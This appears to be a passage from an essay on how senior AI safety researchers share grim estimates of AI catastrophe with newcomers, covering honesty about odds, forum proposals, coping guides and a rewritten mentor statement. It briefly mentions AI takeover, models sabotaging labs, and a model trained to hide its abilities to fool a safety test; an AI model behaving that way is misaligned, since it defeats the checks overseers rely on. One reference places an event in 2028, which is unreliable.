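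An earlier accusation of this kind didn't hold up well. In 2023 Leahy and Alfour called Christiano's silence the loudest in the field. Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views on the dangers of AI or the advantages of developing it more slowly. That same month, a campaign truck had been circling Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which he gave a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom. The director of the group that hired the truck also worked at Leahy's company, Conjecture.

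Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought Leahy and Alfour had misread the people they criticised. Many of those people did not secretly want a complete stop, because they believed that measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. Some people who seem to be concealing their views may instead disagree with their critics.

Coxon's claim is also compatible with everyone reporting their credences truthfully. An executive can calmly tell a journalist that there is a 25% chance of things going very badly, then admit to a colleague over dinner that the thought keeps them awake, without changing the estimate. The evidence for this difference in framing is fair, since Coxon and Hinton both had good access to the people concerned. There is much less evidence that senior researchers privately hold a higher p(doom) than they give in public. An anonymous survey could test this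 by asking them for both figures.

### What newcomers would do with a gap

Suppose a newcomer thinks a senior researcher is equally likely to put p(doom) at 80% or at 10%, then hears them sound calm in an interview. How much the newcomer should relax depends on how often worried researchers sound calm in public.

| Worried researchers who sound calm in public | Newcomer's best guess of this researcher's p(doom) |
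|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One in four | 24% |
| Half | 33% |
| All | 45% |

In the last row, the newcomer learns nothing from the interview, because 45% was already their best guess. Researchers who really put the risk at 10% lose the most, since they can no longer reassure anyone. This supports the defenders' claim that softened odds make sincere reassurance worthless. It also extends Yudkowsky's argument about lying to cover careful wording.

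Newcomers may also overcorrect. Suppose that two pessimists and two optimists among the same ten senior researchers stay quiet because they are busy. The other six still average 45%. A newcomer who has heard about Coxon's claim and assumes that all four are secretly at 80% will arrive at an average of 59%. Senior researchers who keep quiet to spare juniors from gloom could therefore leave them gloomier than the truth would have.

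The newcomer's suspicion does this damage whether or not it is correct, so accusing people of hiding their views also does harm. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, wrote in reply to Leahy and Alfour that nobody should accuse others of bad faith without really strong evidence. He argued that once you treat someone's words as a calculated move, you can't take them at face value and the two of you can't look for the truth together.

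Researchers who speak up late may not regain trust. Zeteo collected posts by lab employees who agreed with Coxon and asked, "what took you all so long?" It also asked whether finding an alignment plan wasn't Hubinger's own job. Other critics suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered that he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival. A newcomer who takes both suspicions seriously will read calm statements as public relations and alarming ones as marketing, so they will learn little from either unless they can ask a senior researcher in private.

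## Proposals for sharing grim views responsibly

A senior researcher who accepts the duty of honesty still has to decide where to share a grim view, whom to tell and what else to say. Most proposals for doing this well come from forum posts, often by people who had just read something frightening. Nobody seems to have tested any of these proposals on junior researchers, so the support for each comes from readers' comments and from findings by climate researchers and doctors.

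### Asking what readers should do

tcelferact, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, was so distressed by titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" that they had begun to visit the forum less often. tcelferact suspected that some authors were unconsciously trying to relieve their own anxiety by making other people anxious, and thought climate reporters often did the same. The proposed remedy was for authors to ask themselves what action they want readers to take, and to have a good answer. Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine passed this test. tcelferact found it harrowing, but it clearly asked readers to support particular political measures.

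This proposal aims to protect motivation without changing the odds an author states. An author can follow it truthfully as long as they believe the action would help, and tcelferact explicitly opposed self-censorship. The climate experiments offer some support, since messages about what people can achieve together were among the few that reliably increased advocacy.

One commenter pushed back a little, saying the forum should put helping people know what was true ahead of how it made them feel when the two conflicted. Nobody in the thread argued otherwise.

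Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thought despair, resignation and generalized anxiety were the least useful emotions for authors to provoke, because people who feel them tend to wait passively for disaster, like an animal playing dead. Anger and moral outrage make people rally others. Miller thought effective altruists suppressed these feelings too much and were left with little except despair, though he acknowledged that outrage feeds tribalism, can motivate violence and gets in the way of objective analysis. tcelferact was sceptical of posts that offered only outrage, but accepted it from authors who also described what they were doing and what they wanted readers to do.

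Miller offered no data, and the attack on Sam Altman's home makes outrage look like a risky substitute for despair. Outrage may also suit campaigners better than junior researchers, who need to spend years thinking carefully about a technical problem.

Another commenter suggested tagging pessimistic posts as actionable or less actionable, so that overwhelmed readers could hide one or both kinds. People who would rather not hear the odds could then avoid them. But tcelferact thought there was something wrong with letting users filter out only the bad news about AI, and worried about missing important information even if the filter hid only the less actionable posts.

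Sharing a grim view responsibly is hardest for an author who sees no useful action. If such authors stayed silent, newcomers would hear only from pessimists with a plan and would underestimate how many experienced people have none. An author might also invent an action just to have one to offer, which would give readers false hope or lead them into a rash campaign. Such authors would do better to say they know of nothing that would help and ask readers to look for a mistake in the argument or an option it overlooks. That request is sincere if the author would change their mind on hearing a good answer. A grim forecast can also help people make decisions unrelated to preventing the catastrophe, such as whether to borrow money for a long degree.

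Some useful actions are very small. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, the August 2026 post that prompted the forum discussion of Greenberg's survey, drew a comment from someone in Philadelphia who found it "a bit crazymaking" to think about AI safety where hardly anyone else did. The commenter advised people in that position to call their senator and representative every month or two, delete Twitter, and otherwise not think about it much.

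### Giving the reasons with the number

Newcomers need to hear the reasons for a grim estimate to find the step they doubt, because they can do little with a number alone except accept or ignore it. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts from April by someone in the field, explains growing pessimism well. The writer asks whether AI safety has passed a point of no return, after which doom is both likely and effectively outside the community's control. They answer no near the top of each of the three parts, so an anxious reader doesn't have to finish the series to find out.

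The opening describes the plan that the writer thought the field was following in mid-2024. AI companies would promise to pause if their models became dangerous. Researchers would align or control AI systems well enough to get useful work out of them, then use them to help solve the remaining problems.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains what went wrong. AI companies' promises were weaker than the writer had hoped, and even Anthropic loosened its own. AI was improving so fast that the writer couldn't rule out that coding would be almost fully automated by 2028. None of the most ambitious research programmes had had a major success. Most of the field's talent had gone to Anthropic, so the field would suffer if Anthropic was wrong about key questions. The US government openly opposed AI safety.

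The last part of *Have we already lost?* lists reasons for optimism. Most safety teams at companies and government institutes had survived. American voters distrusted AI, though mostly over jobs and electricity. Improvised alignment methods had worked on more capable models than some people expected, and the writer had seen no sign of models deliberately sabotaging the labs.

Readers could then dispute individual claims. One thought the writer had exaggerated in saying that the AI safety community no longer really existed independently of Anthropic, and another thought this was plausible for technical work but false for governance and public opinion. When the writer cited European troops in Greenland as a sign that Europe might stand up to Washington, a reader pointed out that there were only about 200 of them. A commenter on the opening part said the 2024 plan belonged to the people around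 Constellation, the Bay Area workplace, and that others had been pursuing different plans. Without that correction, a newcomer might hear that "the plan" had failed and assume there had only been one.

The writer's "no" is less reassuring than it sounds. By the series' definition, the field has lost only if doom is both likely and out of its control, so someone who thinks doom is 80% likely but still preventable would also answer no. The writer could have given a rough probability in one sentence, but without one a newcomer can't tell whether the writer's estimate is closer to 30% or 80%.

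Newcomers also need to know how easily new evidence would change a senior researcher's estimate. A p(doom) of 95% means something different from someone who could imagine moving to 80% within a month than from someone who has barely moved in ten years. This kind of uncertainty can be hard to admit. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby, who has helped run LessWrong, describes a temptation to raise his p(doom) because certainty feels easier to bear than not knowing, and because bad news hurts less when he has no hope to lose. He tries to resist it, and guesses a 3% or 5% chance that things go well. He also warns that depression makes people's predictions gloomier. If other pessimists feel the same temptation, asking them what would change their minds might make their estimates more accurate and easier to hear.

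### Saying who disagrees

Ruby had written a shorter post, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), in the weeks after "Death With Dignity". He noted in a footnote that there was no broad consensus on p(doom) and that some people who disagreed with Yudkowsky just hadn't posted about it recently. This was probably the most useful fact in the guide for readers who were deferring to Yudkowsky, and it belonged in the main text. Ruby added that he was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky because he knew more of the reasoning. A commenter asked whether this meant that Yudkowsky had a stronger argument that he hadn't shared, a natural question when a senior person mentions reasons without giving them.

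Another commenter had followed the forum for a long time and could explain some of the technical problems, but couldn't judge which experts to trust. As they understood it, most people on LessWrong were telling them they were going to die and should quit their job and take out loans to rush through an advanced degree in machine learning.

Several people corrected this. One called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier, perhaps a dramatic one, even among AI safety experts close to the LessWrong community. The commenter thought his views wouldn't make any sensible average of expert opinion extremely pessimistic. They added that even a 0.1% chance of disaster was ample cause for concern, but that the difference between 10% and 90% matters when choosing a career. Others explained that grants could pay for retraining, and that the field also needed software engineers, operations staff and local group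 organizers.

Telling newcomers about disagreement makes deference less dangerous, and speakers can do it without being any less truthful if they describe the disagreement accurately. A range alone describes it poorly. If nine out of ten researchers put p(doom) at 10% and the other puts it at 95%, the average is 18.5%. If one says 10% and nine say 95%, the average is 86.5%. In both cases, a speaker could truthfully say that estimates run from 10% to 95%. The speaker should also say roughly how many people hold each view and when they last stated it, since many estimates from 2022 are now badly out of date.

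Disagreement can paralyse people too. A third reader of Ruby's guide saw good arguments for doom and couldn't refute them, but suspected that reading the right blogs could have made them feel the same about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering. They had learned to distrust feeling convinced, so hearing that experts disagree wouldn't tell them what to do.

### Finding one's own way to cope

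Most of Ruby's 2022 guide is about what people can do once they are frightened. He told readers to work out what they expected to happen, take weeks or months to absorb it, and accept that they might not be able to contribute yet. He guessed that everyone who thinks doom is likely has to find their own way to live with it, as Bensinger also advised. But he insisted that their approach should keep them in touch with reality, even when that is uncomfortable. The guide addresses distress and rash action without encouraging false beliefs.

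Ruby warned in particular about the unilateralist's curse. When many people decide separately whether to try something risky, whoever most overestimates its benefits goes ahead. If 20 people consider a harmful plan and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly judging it worthwhile, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will try it. Ruby urged anyone planning political action to first talk to others in the field, who had probably already thought of the plan and seen problems with it.

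Part of his argument for patience is now out of date. He wrote that even people with the shortest timelines measured them in years, and that nobody expected AGI that year, but in November 2026 Christiano saw a meaningful risk of takeover within six to twelve months. A newcomer still has good reasons to sleep before making a big decision, but can no longer assume that everyone thinks there is plenty of time.

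*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* lists Ruby's guide first, marked "Start here", followed by more than a dozen other attitudes, including Ladish's advice to play to one's outs. In a pair of essays on the list, Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba describe ways to be okay. Sabien's is to judge yourself by whether you did your best with what you had. That standard works at any p(doom) because it doesn't depend on any prediction about whether humanity will survive.

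Ruby later decided that his advice was fine but not "a full answer" to expecting everyone he valued to be destroyed within a decade or two. By 2025 he had a baby daughter and didn't know whether she would live to be a teenager. In the longer guide, he says the only legitimate ways to change a painful feeling are to make one's beliefs truer or to change the world. He rules out believing comforting falsehoods, or distracting oneself so thoroughly that one might as well not believe in the danger. Otherwise he lets the feeling stay and still tries to enjoy good food and time with his child.

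These guides are for people who have already heard the grim view. A senior researcher can link to one, but that won't make the news less frightening. The comments don't show how well the guides work, though one reader called the 2022 guide the most sensible post on LessWrong in weeks.

### Talking in private and in groups

In a private conversation, a mentor can ask whether a junior researcher wants to hear a numerical estimate before giving one, much as the hospital staff in one cancer trial repeatedly checked how much their patients wanted to know. The mentor can also check whether the junior researcher has misunderstood. Neither practice makes the mentor less truthful, provided the mentor would give the same figure in public.

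In the thread under Ruby's 2022 guide, for example, a reader wanted to help while still paying for rent and food, but doubted that they could write a persuasive grant proposal. Someone told them that 80,000 Hours and another organisation offered personal career advice, and that one major fund's application forms weren't very complicated. The reader hadn't known that 80,000 Hours gave individual advice, and called the reply "very encouraging".

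Many people don't seek this kind of help even when it exists. In the discussion of Greenberg's survey, a coach with close ties to effective altruism reported only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences in nearly five years, and fewer than half became clients. One directory listed 80 therapists and coaches, but the survey post's writer, who had looked for a therapist, hadn't found the existing directories very helpful and wanted a vetted list of people who already understood AI safety work. A mentor may therefore help a fellow more by introducing them to a particular person than by sending a link to a directory.

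Peer groups are cheaper than therapists. An employee of Rethink Wellbeing, which runs free groups that teach methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, said that past participants seemed to gain 4 to 8 hours of productive work a week, or 10 to 20% of a 40-hour week. The survey post's writer got an estimate from an AI model that the whole field loses 6 to 7% of its output to mental health problems, or about two and a half hours per person a week. Both figures could be right if the groups mostly attract people who are struggling. But Rethink Wellbeing was advertising its programme, past participants came from effective altruism more generally, and the employee mentioned no comparison group.

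Groups that meet to work may also help. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people from competing organisations compared how they were handling the same problems. The meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but the commenter later realised that they had felt less alone. *A modest case for hope* gives an organiser's view. Its writer was running a fellowship on AGI safety and had rarely felt so inspired as when walking into the room with the participants, though this doesn't show how the participants felt.

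A group can also make its members more frightened, as Valentine feared when he asked the community to reconsider its focus on doom in 2028. A group is probably safer if it includes a few people who disagree about the odds or who work on something else.

### Deliberate reassurance

Some senior researchers try to comfort newcomers directly. Boaz Barak, a computer science professor at Harvard who also works on alignment at OpenAI, posted *You will be OK* on LessWrong around New Year 2026. He wrote it because another post and its comments had made him concerned for the forum's young readers.

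He argued that a society should prepare for even an unlikely catastrophe, but that an individual who can't control the risk should focus on the futures in which it doesn't happen. Americans and Russians grew up with a real possibility of nuclear war and still went about their lives. He thought that even people whose job is to reduce the risk shouldn't spend all their time worrying about it, because that would be bad for them and their work.

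So many readers objected to the title that Barak added an explanation on 1 January. He meant that AI will most likely improve life enormously for the vast majority of people, and that people should live from day to day on the working hypothesis that they will be OK. He didn't mean that every reader would be OK or that catastrophe was impossible. He kept the short title, though he admitted that a more accurate one would have said he believed readers would "most likely" be OK and should usually act on that assumption.

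Barak's essay is honest, but its title overstates what he believes, and a frightened person may remember only the title. A critic of "Death With Dignity" could make the same complaint about Yudkowsky's "0%". One commenter suggested "act like you will be OK" instead, which gives the advice without promising the outcome. Senior researchers who put p(doom) at 90% could sincerely give that advice, but they couldn't sincerely make Barak's prediction.

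Another commenter argued that a likely good outcome doesn't justify ignoring the bad ones, noting that people wear seatbelts although most car journeys end safely, and avoid smoking although most smokers don't get lung cancer. Barak replied that he had recommended such precautions, and had only advised against dwelling on the danger after taking them.

Barak and Ruby both reject comforting falsehoods but disagree about whether people should keep thinking about doom. Ruby refuses to look away from it deliberately, while Barak wants people to put what they can't control out of their minds. Greenberg's survey supports Barak's advice for people already working in the field, since many of them had trouble switching off and few seem at risk of forgetting about AI. Ruby was more worried about the rest of the world, which he thinks spends far too little time looking at the danger.

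Some readers objected to Barak being the one to offer comfort. One, who was young and felt adrift, said it was much easier to feel OK as a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at a leading AI company, and compared him to someone on a hill reassuring villagers on the beach as a tsunami approaches. Barak accepted that he was comfortable and that young people face more uncertainty about jobs than he does, but said his position would give him little or no protection if AI caused extinction.

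That is a fair answer about who would die, but it doesn't address the suspicion that optimists are more likely to join AI companies, or that working at one makes people more optimistic. One commenter suspected that the companies strongly select for optimism. Another agreed, and found it all the more striking that so many well-informed employees, including Barak, were still deeply concerned.

The angriest critic worked at MIRI and wrote as a member of Barak's intended audience. Barak kept saying that the future was hard to predict, and the critic answered that uncertainty was "the heart of the problem". Young people can plan for a weak economy, the critic argued, but they can't plan when they don't know whether AI will automate a few jobs or nearly all of them. Equally distinguished experts also contradict each other, so people who can't judge the arguments "surrender to dread". The critic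 added that Barak was earning millions from what might be humanity's biggest mistake while telling others to lighten up. Barak eventually granted that he might not have addressed what worried people most and that nobody should take his views on faith. The critic was surprised at how much they had cleared up. That took several rounds of questions, which a one-way post of reassurance doesn't allow.

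By contrast, *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, a post by a young person with the same fears, seems to have comforted some of its readers. An 18-year-old student in China commented that it made them feel less alone and think they could go on doing meaningful things. The student's classmates weren't really aware of what was coming, and the student had just held a winter solstice gathering for three people. This is only one comment, but it suggests that young readers may want company more than they want to hear that the odds are good.

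Barak (2026) later gave more limited encouragement in *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur*, which urged students to adapt to AI after he found that many at Harvard weren't using coding agents. He explained in the comments that the piece was about economic adaptation, not physical survival, but a fellow academic who admired his work still called it "tone-deaf and perhaps even dangerous". Barak told another critic, whose profile gave a p(doom) of 92%, to think of it as advice for the other 8%. Even an extreme pessimist can honestly give advice like this, as long as they make clear from the start that it assumes humanity survives.

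### Rewriting a bare statement

Suppose a senior researcher tells a new fellow, "We have a 5% chance and your project will not matter." The first claim is about humanity's survival, and the second, about one project, doesn't follow from it. A project that doubled humanity's odds would raise a 5% chance of survival to about 9.5%. The researcher may mean only that this project tackles the wrong problem, but the fellow could easily conclude that no project would help.

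A fuller version, with invented figures, might go like this:

> I put our chance of surviving advanced AI at about 5%. That's a judgement I can't prove. I think there's a 20% chance that somebody finds an alignment method that works on systems smarter than us before anyone builds one. If they do, there's a 50% chance that the leading company uses it, and then a 40% chance that nobody else builds something unsafe. That makes 4%, and I add 1% for ways of surviving that I haven't thought of. Plenty of people who know as much as I do think our chances are several times better, mostly because they disagree with my 20%. I suggest talking to one of them as well. I don't think your project will help, because your test assumes that the model isn't trying to fool it. Before you spend the summer on it, I suggest taking two weeks to try the test on a model trained to hide its abilities. If the test works,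 I'm wrong, and I'd like to know. If it doesn't, I'll introduce you to two people whose projects look more promising to me.

The estimate is still 5%, since 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the researcher adds 0.01 for everything they have overlooked. The fellow can now disagree with part of it. If they talk to an optimist and decide that the chance of finding a method in time is 60% rather than 20%, their own estimate becomes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.01, or 13%. They might also think that the added 1% is too little. "I put" replaces "We have" because the original wording made one person's opinion sound like the field's.

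Many researchers don't reach their p(doom) by multiplying three numbers, and one who made up the steps afterwards would mislead the fellow. Someone whose 5% is mostly a hunch should say so. Similarly, "I don't think it will help" is honest only if the researcher is somewhat unsure. A researcher who is certain the project won't help should say that and explain why.

The criticism of the project may be the most useful part. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout in the field usually comes from a lack of hope, and advises people to stop their work if they conclude it is too unlikely to help. The diagnosis is doubtful, since at least half of the burnt-out people in Greenberg's survey can't have reported hopelessness or depression. But the advice is sensible for someone who has another project to move to, and the rewritten statement gives the fellow an easy way to find out whether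 to move.

Rewording a grim view doesn't change it, so if the fellow asks whether the researcher thinks AI will probably kill them both, the answer is still yes. *I have hope* defines hope as thinking that success is possible and worth making more likely, and the researcher could truthfully claim to have hope in that sense. But most people would take the word to mean that success is fairly likely, so the researcher would have to repeat the 5% alongside it. A calm tone may not help much either, since neutral and emotional climate messages worried listeners about equally.

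The rewrite also depends on the researcher having something useful to suggest. A researcher who thinks no project will help has to leave out the two-week test and the introductions, and can only ask the fellow to look for a mistake in the reasoning. Some fellows would enjoy that challenge, but others would reasonably decide to do something else with their lives, and the researcher couldn't prevent this without misleading them.

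The longer version takes more than a minute to say, and a fellow who repeats it to friends will probably remember the 5% but not the arithmetic. The researcher could also send a written copy, so that anyone who hears the number second-hand can ask to see it.
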